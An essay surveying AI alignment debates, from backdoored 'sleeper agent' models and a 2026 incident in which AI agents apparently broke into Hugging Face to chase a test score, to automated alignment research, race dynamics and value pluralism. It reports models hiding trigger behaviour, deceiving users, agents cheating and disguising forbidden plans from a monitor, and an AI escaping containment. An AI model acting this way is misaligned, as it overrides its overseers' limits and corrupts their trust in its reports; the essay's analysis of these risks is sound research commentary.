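Researchers can test remedies before products fail by training a model to misbehave on purpose. They call this a "model organism", after the fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. Because the experimenters know what is wrong with the model, they can tell whether a remedy worked. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour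 sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the fault. A later experiment had more success. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it, and three did.

So the method produces discouraging results as well as encouraging ones, which is a reason to trust it. Its weakness is that a planted fault may be easier to find, or harder to remove, than one that arises by accident in ordinary training.

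Iteration also depends on people noticing each failure and being able to undo it. Westover and Khandelwal, in a post they helped write for Redwood Research, argue that correction acts as a filter, because developers fix the misaligned agents they detect while the undetected ones survive. Suppose a company runs 100 agents. In each round of training, five drift into misbehaviour that its tests catch and one into misbehaviour that they miss. The company repairs the five every time. After ten rounds, its tests still find five faulty agents, but about ten others have hidden faults. The company can avoid this only by preventing the drift or by improving its tests faster than hidden faults build up.

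The July break-in was visible and recoverable, but only narrowly. Hugging Face reported it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only days later that its own models were responsible. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* cites a Reuters report that the AI was loose for almost a week. The essay compares people who were reassured by the modest damage to a patient who learns he has cancer and decides it can't be serious because his first symptom is a mild cough. But it accepts that early incidents make people pay attention and so provide a few extra chances. That is most of what the iteration argument needs for now, but it would not be enough if a later system could avoid notice until it was too late to stop.

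### How far the optimists go

Garriga-Alonso goes furthest. Transformer reports that he left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control. Even he says he is only "fairly convinced" and wants people to keep watching for signs that he is wrong.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says he thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, improving a model would feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He hopes people will not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They would only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, then hand it the harder problem. A reader commenting on the post points out a danger in this plan. Human science corrects itself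 partly because different groups make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake and miss it in one another's work.

Dalrymple's change of mind is the most striking. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. He still called the lower figure "unacceptable". By July, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, his estimate was below 5%. His main evidence is long conversations with successive models, some of which began to strike him as wise in 2025, and he admits he can't transfer this evidence to anyone else. In a dialogue with Dalrymple on the "natural abstraction of good", Gabriel Alfour objects that models regularly lie to him and give contradictory moral answers depending on how he words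 the question. Dalrymple concedes that models often try to deceive their users, but he blames this partly on the hostile instructions that companies give them.

His low estimate of doom also leaves out biological humans' gradual loss of power to AI, which he considers "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. He even thinks we should avoid keeping the far future under human control. Most people who ask whether AI is departing from human values would probably count this loss of power as a departure, so his estimate shouldn't reassure them much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who says that anyone giving such probabilities, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess".

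All three men took these positions before the break-in became public. Garriga-Alonso's essay was online by late November 2025, Leike's post is dated 22 January 2026, and Dalrymple's interview came out on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face's report. None of them was responding to the summer's events, which challenge some of their positions more than others. They challenge Garriga-Alonso's most, because he had written that models were getting better at following their developers' intentions and that cheating was fading with each release. Dalrymple had already blamed rewards from automatic checkers for teaching o3 to lie and urged companies to stop using them. An agent that breaks into a company for the sake of a test score fits that complaint, but it also suggests that the industry is not training models in the way his optimism requires. Leike had claimed only that researchers could correct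 the faults they could see.

People are often optimistic about current models but worried about their successors. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* attributes a falling estimate of risk mainly to the properties of language models, but guesses that only 10–20% of the alignment work is done and that the rest will not be finished in time.

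### Automated researchers and ten known faults

Leike's plan depends on whether AI can do useful alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study he co-wrote with Wen, Qiu and others, reported that AI agents beat human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried automated research on ten familiar faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts, leaks of private information and specification gaming.

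For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then posted its score for the others to see and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and the experimenters threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

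The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 40 to 85 out of 100 would have closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%. The experimenters used three to five tests for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closed 80% of the distance on two tests and none on the third, an ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore gained nothing by improving results on one test while ignoring another.

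The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the distance, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

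Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents averaged 85% and the human proposals 20%, though the human figure is an average of six people's ideas, not their best attempt. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted a plan and never saw its results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of three points (one standard deviation), the luckiest would look about eight points better than it was. Anthropic thinks the result supports a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

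A monitor caught 39 attempts to cheat among the agents' 1,601 methods, and none became a reported result. In most cases the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from its reviewer. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots.

This is good evidence that AI can use few resources to reduce faults for which a decent test exists. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to those faults, and they did not check whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also expect harder faults to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could then keep improving but still fall behind capability, where results come back faster.

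### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put much less weight on what happens inside a model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They treat inventing a method, building products on it and adopting those products as separate stages. Adoption requires people and firms to reorganise their work. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs in them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill, and for good reason. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases.

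On this view, slow adoption gives institutions time to act. A system that badly misinterprets its instructions will fail at small jobs, so sensible firms won't trust it with large ones. Companies can also limit each system to the access its task requires, monitor it, audit it and install automatic cut-outs like those used by stock exchanges. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model's own alignment can provide much of the protection against misuse. A request for a persuasive email could come from a shop or a swindler, and the model can't distinguish between them, so the defences have to be in spam filters, banks and browsers. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, argues more simply that people will test AI systems and fix the problems they find, as they do with other technologies.

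The argument is strong against predictions that AI will transform hospitals or courts in a year or two, but weaker where developers are the first to use their own systems. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal research model, so the harm came before any outside institution had decided whether to adopt it. If AI speeds up AI research, that will also happen inside companies that need nobody's permission to use their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the failure was in containment, a kind of control they want companies to take seriously.

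Managing the gap also requires ordinary institutions with some power. According to Transformer, Russell thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to meet the standards society sets for nuclear reactors.

### LeCun on losing control

LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after many years as Meta's chief AI scientist, told Axios that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He has given several technical reasons over the years, some better than others.

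*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that animals seek dominance because evolution made them compete, and that intelligence alone brings no such drive. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will want power for its own sake, but it does little against the argument about instrumental goals, in which a machine seeks power because power helps it achieve some other goal.

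Another concerns competence. LeCun has argued in lectures that language models are a dead end because they write one small piece of text at a time and their errors accumulate. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be correct only about 37% of the time, and much longer answers would almost never be correct. The formula assumes that models never notice and correct their mistakes, but they now often do. METR has also measured steep growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction.

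His third reason is a design he proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) for a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses those with the lowest cost. Designers would fix part of the cost function, and training couldn't alter that part. Safety rules placed there would constrain the system whatever it learned. The designers would still have to write down a cost that captures what people want, the problem Wiener raised in 1960. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on language models, the design LeCun wants to replace.

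## Who steers AI: company power or users' choices

The fourth comparison, between where the industry is heading and what the public wants, depends on who decides what to build and what they stand to gain.

Some critics, many of them social scientists, think a handful of companies steer AI under pressure from investors and rivals, while everyone else lives with the results. Their opponents think people already steer the industry by using some products and ignoring others, and that officials who overrode those choices would take AI further from human values. Yann LeCun partly agrees with both sides. He fears that a few companies will control AI, and he thinks regulation would help them do it.

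### Thin and thick alignment

Alondra Nelson, a social scientist who was acting director of the White House science office under President Biden, calls the usual technical work "thin alignment". In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), an Oxford podcast, she describes it as the "bare minimum", checking that a range of inputs produces fairly reliable outputs. She points to young people who became infatuated with chatbots and in some cases harmed or killed themselves, even though the chatbots had probably passed such checks. Companies were hurrying to release products before their competitors, and she thinks they should have asked much earlier what would happen when people turned to chatbots for therapy or companionship, as people naturally would.

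Her alternative, thick alignment, takes its name from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", which tries to capture what people's actions mean to them as well as what they do. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* explains that thick alignment involves examining how people use a system, what incentives surround it and who holds power over whom. It also involves giving the people affected a part in the decisions, on the principle that anyone who exercises power over others owes them a justification they could reasonably accept.

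Brookings (2025) uses Nelson's terms more narrowly, to distinguish a system that superficially meets its criteria from one with a deeper grasp of human values. In that sense, a developer could make alignment thicker by training a better model. Nelson is mainly describing a better way for people to make decisions, which training a model cannot provide.

She tried something like it in government. Before publishing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, her team consulted the public for about a year, and each member kept two hours free every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high school students. Under the resulting principles, people should know, for example, when an AI system has helped decide whether they get a mortgage or a job, and be able to challenge the result.

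Nelson also admires the Human Genome Project's programme on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. When a Chinese researcher edited human genes, she says, the international community condemned him almost at once because it had discussed such cases for years. She admits that the discussion didn't stop him. A company could likewise ignore a public conversation about chatbots, so thick alignment needs some reason for companies to take part. Nelson offers two: people will not fully adopt products they distrust, and some companies privately want common rules so they don't have to compete by cutting corners.

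Experimental evidence also supports her complaint that tests of single models are too narrow. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents did but scored worse on the constitution's ethical principles. This suggests that a company can't test one agent and assume the result holds for a department of them. The study doesn't prove that perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned organisation, because nobody had shown that each agent was perfectly aligned to begin with.

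### Choosing what to build

In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) reject the idea that technology has a "singular, inevitable path" and the belief that whatever raises productivity will eventually raise wages. That belief confuses workers' average output with what one more worker would add, which is what an employer considers when hiring. Suppose ten cashiers serve 1,000 customers a day. The shop installs self-checkout machines, keeps four cashiers and still serves 1,000. Output per cashier has risen from 100 customers to 250, but a fifth cashier would add almost nothing, so the shop has no reason to hire one. Customers now do the scanning, and their groceries are hardly any cheaper.

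The alternative is technology that makes workers' skills more valuable. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics. The first tells untrained people what to do, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which is new work with almost nobody to displace. Only the third kind of technology, which creates new tasks for people, is unambiguously good for workers.

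Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies may not buy such tools even if they are useful, because managers may care less about how much value a firm creates than about who gets it. In an invented example, a firm creates 100 units of value. Skilled workers get 40 because nobody can replace them, and shareholders get 60. Automation lowers the total to 90 but leaves workers with only 15 and shareholders with 75, so the managers automate even though it makes the firm less productive. Developers then build what these managers want to buy, and start-ups build what the largest developers might acquire. The field's long-standing ambition to match every human ability also encourages automation.

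Firms often reply that competition leaves them no choice. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that firms in countries where labour has more power have made different choices about automation and still compete in world markets. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans finds this answer compelling.

Acemoglu and colleagues have less evidence about AI itself. They admit that there is no authoritative estimate of how investment is split between automation and tools that help workers, and that such tools may be less profitable. Their remedies include taxing hiring no more heavily than software purchases, enforcing competition law, and using public money to buy better tools for nurses and teachers. Acemoglu was still urging this change of direction in July 2026, in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*. The remedies would matter much less if AI soon learned to maintain the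 spacecraft too, but he and his co-authors think that is a long way off.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever plotted against anyone. People influence governments and economies deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply because these institutions need them. A government has to keep its taxpayers, clerks and soldiers reasonably content, and even a dictator needs police who will carry out his orders. Kulveit and colleagues think most of people's influence is of this second kind, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens, which gives some idea of what losing this influence might look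 like.

If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose that influence, even if nobody intended it. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that did not, and governments would face the same pressure from rival states.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. If the economy grew tenfold while household spending only doubled, people would be twice as rich, but their spending would fall from 70% to 14% of the economy. Most of the economy would then be producing for someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and warn that growth and apparent prosperity could hide it. In their worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

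Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would support people financially but would not restore their leverage over the state. They would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer need them for its revenue.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. In real societies, people who see their position slipping organise, and their opposition changes what happens next. People also act on what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if the bank was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

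He is right that a society would resist losing its power, but he doesn't show whether it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion against such resistance. Resistance is also easier while employers and governments still need the people who might refuse to work. The outcome therefore depends on timing and on the premise that AI will be able to replace people in nearly every role. If some essential work still requires people, the people who do it keep some bargaining power.

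### The case for letting people choose

The opposing camp starts from the same observation about markets. Nobody plans a city's coffee supply, yet people can buy the coffee they like because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by providing it. A woman who pays for a chatbot to help with her accounts, and cancels an AI companion after a week, shows two companies something about what she values, and unlike answering a poll, paying requires her to give something up. Her neighbour can keep the companion and do his own accounts, but a regulator who permits only one kind of assistant chooses for both of them.

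LeCun thinks this freedom depends on having many assistants to choose from. He expects them to increasingly shape what people read and ask and, according to the CFA Institute (2026), has warned against letting a few American or Chinese firms control them. He wants a variety of assistants for the same reason people want a variety of newspapers. He supports open-source AI, which outsiders can adapt and improve, and The Decoder reports that he imagines people contributing to it much as they do to Wikipedia.

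LeCun opposes restricting AI partly because people would lose its benefits. When the US government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, he said "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" and compared the decision to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

Acemoglu and colleagues, who disagree with much of this argument, provide one of the best examples for it. Food couriers in China have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, and couriers with hearing impairments received worse reviews. In 2024, without an order from any regulator, developers at one delivery company added a chatbot that converted between speech and text, and the gap in reviews closed. A rule that delayed such tools by a year would have left the couriers with worse reviews for another year, and hardly anyone would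 have noticed, because people rarely miss a product that doesn't exist yet.

The camp also doubts that regulators would act for the public. In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms get rules that suit them (Tech Newsday, *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, 2023). Large companies can afford to comply with expensive rules, while small ones and volunteers often can't. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, which had its own interest in open models, but he has kept to the argument since leaving. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) summarises a similar speech he gave at a United Nations event.

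Acemoglu and colleagues also provide some evidence for this suspicion. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more of doctors' work, and most research finds that occupational licensing raises prices without clearly improving service.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that shutting most researchers out of the most advanced AI would make it more dangerous. He thinks medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a well-funded public research effort that could compete with the private companies.

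### What a purchase can't show

A choice shows only which of the available options someone preferred. Ride-hailing is an example. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their earnings fell from 67% of the national average to 55%. Millions of people chose this kind of work over their alternatives, and passengers gained as well. A regulator who had protected the old taxi trade would have prevented these benefits. But the drivers' choice doesn't show that they liked the terms, and they had no say in whether the companies would later replace them with driverless cars.

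The people affected by an AI tool often don't choose it. An airline, for example, decides which tool its mechanics will use. Caroline Green, who interviewed Nelson for the Oxford podcast, described people who ring their doctor's surgery, can't get past the automated system and may give up on seeing a doctor. The surgery buys the system, so the purchase doesn't show whether patients want to talk to a machine.

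AI products may also change what people want, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". Advertising and fashion do this too, so users' choices should still count, but there is reason to give them less weight when a product is hard to leave, like the companion chatbot.

The argument that users steer AI through their choices is therefore strongest for products like the couriers' chatbot, where the users enjoy the benefits and would notice the faults. It is weakest for decisions about how quickly to build more powerful systems, because customers cannot choose a slower race between AI companies when they buy a product.

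### Two companies in a race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between developing AI slowly, with more safety testing, and racing. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented and include everything the companies care about, such as profit, reputation and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B slows down, company A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing down and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing A's chief executive with a more cautious one who faced the same payoffs wouldn't help, and neither would a promise to slow down, because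 each company would gain by breaking it.

A penalty could change the outcome. If a government fined any racing company 1.5, racing would be worth 2.5 against a slow rival and 0.5 against a racing one. Slowing would then be better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, provided the companies expect to pay it. If the government caught only half of the racing companies, the fine would have to be more than 2.

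Verification can make restraint the better choice for a company that expects its rival to keep the agreement, but a large enough penalty makes it the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose the companies agree to slow down, inspectors check them, and either company may start racing as soon as it learns that the other has cheated. If the inspectors catch a cheat in time, both companies race and get 2. If they don't, the cheat gets 4. If *q* is the probability of being caught in time, a cheat gets 4 − 2*q* on average. When *q* is above one half, that is less than the 3 each company gets if both keep the agreement. Even with good inspectors, though, a company that is sure its rival will cheat should still race.

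Some of what people in the industry say fits the example. Nelson hears that companies would like common rules, as the example predicts if they prefer 3 to 2, and Jacob Coxon's account of why his colleagues at Anthropic carried on fits too. But "our rivals would do it anyway" is also a convenient excuse. The evidence from countries with stronger labour institutions suggests that firms sometimes exaggerate how little choice they have, although it concerns firms that buy automation and may not apply to those developing the most capable models.

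The real payoffs are uncertain, and companies may disagree about them. A company that thought racing might end in loss of control might value racing alone at only 2.5, and would slow down if it trusted its rival to do so, even without inspectors. A company that expected the winner to dominate the world economy might value it at 10 instead of 4, and inspectors would have to catch more than seven cheats in eight. Companies that compete year after year can also discourage cheating by punishing it later, but not if the first to pull ahead stays ahead for good.

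There are also more than two companies. If ten had to keep an agreement and each had a 95% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would keep it would be about 60%. This is a problem for anyone who fears both concentrated power, as LeCun does, and a race, as the critics do. Spreading the most advanced AI among more developers would reduce the power of each, but inspectors would have more developers to inspect.

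The table also leaves out the public. Two airlines that agree to keep fares high face the same payoffs, since both do well if they keep the agreement and each could do better by breaking it. But the public wants the agreement to fail, because competition lowers fares. Someone who trusts users' choices can fairly ask whether AI companies that agree to slow down are protecting the public or themselves.

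Suppose racing gives the public benefits worth 2 more than restraint would, but adds a 1% chance of a disaster. If the harm from the disaster would be 100, the expected loss is 1 and the public is better off with the race, but if it would be 500, the expected loss is 5 and the public should want the companies to slow down. LeCun thinks catastrophe is very unlikely and Coxon thinks it could come within years, so they could agree on every payoff in the companies' table and still want opposite policies.

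## Whose values: disagreement among people and how models' answers compare

Both sides in the argument over who steers AI appeal to what people want, but people want different things. Value pluralism is the fact that people hold different and sometimes incompatible values, with no agreed way to rank them. Philosophers also use "pluralism" for a claim about value itself. Smart and colleagues contrast it with monism, the view that a single good, such as happiness, explains why anything else is worth having. A monist can in principle weigh honesty against kindness by asking which makes people happier. For a pluralist, love, knowledge, justice and piety are each good in themselves and can't be measured on a common scale.

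This matters for measuring the gap between AI and human values, because the measurement needs a definite set of human values to compare against. If a chatbot started advising young women to let their parents choose their husbands, it would move closer to the values of some fathers but further from those of their daughters, and nobody could say whether it had moved closer to "human values". Arvan, a critic whom Smart and colleagues cite, goes further and gives lasting moral disagreement as one reason he thinks reliable alignment with human values is impossible.

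### Three majorities in a circle

Voting can fail to settle a disagreement because it doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose a developer has to decide whether its chatbot should put candour, kindness, or caution (sending the patient to a doctor) first when a patient asks about a worrying test result. Three groups of equal size rank these options differently.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
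| 1 | Candour | Kindness | Caution |
| 2 | Kindness | Caution | Candour |
| 3 | Caution | Candour | Kindness |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer candour to kindness, groups 1 and 2 prefer kindness to caution, and groups 2 and 3 prefer caution to candour. Each majority contains two thirds of the people, but their preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Whichever value the developer puts first, two thirds of the public would prefer one particular alternative.

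The developer could hold the votes one after another, but then their order decides the result. If the first vote is between candour and kindness, candour wins and then loses to caution. If it is between kindness and caution, kindness wins and then loses to candour. The value left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can get any result and still truthfully report a majority at every step.

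Training on human ratings runs into the same problem. A reward function gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent majority preferences that form a circle. If the developer pools equal numbers of ratings from the three groups, every comparison splits two to one, and the usual way of fitting scores gives all three answers the same score. The reward function then treats people as indifferent, although everyone has a firm preference. The result also depends on the mix of raters. If group 1 supplies 60% of the raters and the others 20% each, candour beats kindness by 80 to 20 and caution by 60 to 40, while kindness beats caution by 80 to 20. The model would learn group 1's ranking exactly, and the developer could describe that ranking as what people prefer.

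The example proves only that circles can happen. If more than half of the people put the same value first, that value beats every rival. Those who still think human values are a reasonable target say that people share a core of values, that fair procedures can settle the remaining disagreements, or that different communities can have different models. How well these approaches work depends on how much people disagree and what they disagree about.

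### What 1,500 people asked for

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023 from 1,500 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Each participant imagined writing core principles for an AI and described in a few sentences how it should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the answers into 51 values. These were the most common values.

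| Value | Share who asked for it |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Being helpful, friendly or loving | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Keeping people safe | 21% |
| Being easy to understand | 19% |
| Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 18% |

Nobody asked for an untruthful AI, but people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the model to collect information from all sides and let them judge. Others wanted sources, preferably the consensus of experts, and a smaller group pointed to procedures such as peer review. Still others wanted facts that are unpopular or that "political correctness" suppresses. A model that repeats the expert consensus would please the second group and annoy the last. One participant who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines regarded the accurate answers as propaganda. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up to the dataset,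 separates wanting an AI to be honest, in the sense of not lying, from wanting its statements to be correct, since an honest model can still be mistaken.

People openly disagreed on other subjects. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not, with the rest in between. Some asked for empathy even if it was fake, while others found the idea creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. Restrictions on what a model will discuss came up in 11% of answers, of which 65% favoured them and 23% objected. One objector described a model that refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Of all participants, 18% didn't want an AI to be biased or to influence its users' opinions, though some of them complained of a Eurocentric bias and others of a "woke" one.

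The low percentages in the table don't by themselves show disagreement. Someone who asks for truth may also want politeness but forget to mention it, and people may leave out qualities that chatbots already have. When the same participants rated a fixed list of qualities from 0 to 100, they looked much more united. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports averages of 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 87 for fluency. An item about values averaged only 54 and had the widest spread of answers.

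The idea of a shared core of values has real support, as long as the values are stated in general terms. The core is mostly what people would want from a good reference librarian. It gives developers little help with questions people disagree about, such as whether a machine should comfort them or how far it should protect them from themselves.

People also do not always rate answers according to the qualities they say they want. PRISM participants rated answers to their own questions from up to four models at a time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the ratings were linked at least as strongly to length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had never mentioned, as to accuracy, creativity and the other qualities it had listed. However, they used crude measures of the listed qualities, calculated from the text of the answers. People who gave a quality high priority did tend to favour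 models that other participants considered strong on it, so their stated priorities reflected their preferences to some extent.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how people who sincerely want the truth can help train a model to be less accurate.

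PRISM is more varied than most such datasets, but it doesn't represent the world. Its participants all spoke English, and those analysed were born in 75 countries but lived in only 35. Two people who independently sorted a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Truthfulness has such a wide lead that different coders would probably still rank it first, but the order of the values below it could easily change.

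### Turning opinions into a distance

Researchers use existing opinion surveys to compare a model's answers with those of whole countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic started much of this work with *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 came from the Pew Research Center and 353 from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and work. For each question, they recorded the share of a country's respondents who chose each option and the probability the model gave it.

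They compared the two with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. *CultureBank* (2024), a later project that uses the same measure, writes it as

JSD(P ‖ Q) = √(½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M))

P is the country's answers, Q is the model's, and M is the average of the two. D measures how far a set of answers departs from that average. It is the sum, over all the options, of each option's share times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the average share.

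Take a question with two options on which a country splits 70/30 and a model 90/10. The average is 80/20.

- Country: 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.041
- Model: 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.053

The mean of these, about 0.047 bits, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its square root, about 0.22, is the distance. Durmus and colleagues subtract the distance from 1 to get a similarity, here about 0.78, and average the similarities over all the questions.

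A model that never gave the minority's answer would still score about 0.59, so a similarity of 0.78 doesn't mean that the model agrees with 78% of the country. The measure also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" gets the same distance, 1, as one that always answers "strongly disagree". For this reason, some later studies use a different measure for ordered answers.

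The most serious weakness is the use of national averages. If half of a country's people split 90/10 on a question and the other half split 10/90, the country as a whole splits 50/50. A model that also splits 50/50 then gets a perfect similarity score of 1, even though its similarity to each half is only about 0.62. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a national average hides a great deal of variation.

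Averages across countries can also hide disagreement. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched each of its six closest countries about equally well, though those countries matched one another less evenly. This is roughly what one would expect if the model's answers fell somewhere between theirs.

### Where the models' answers fall

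The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English, and most of the people who rated its answers for helpfulness were North Americans. The model's answers were also much less divided than those of any population. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

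Asking the model how someone from Russia would answer brought its answers closer to Russian opinion, but asking the questions in Russian did not. Some of those closer answers reflected stereotypes. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model was far too liberal by default, choosing that answer less than 1% of the time, and far too conservative when asked to answer as a Russian would, choosing it 74% of the time.

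Later research has mostly confirmed the lean. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study that compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with national surveys and found all five models' answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for brought their answers closer to the survey results for 71–81% of countries but did not remove the lean entirely.

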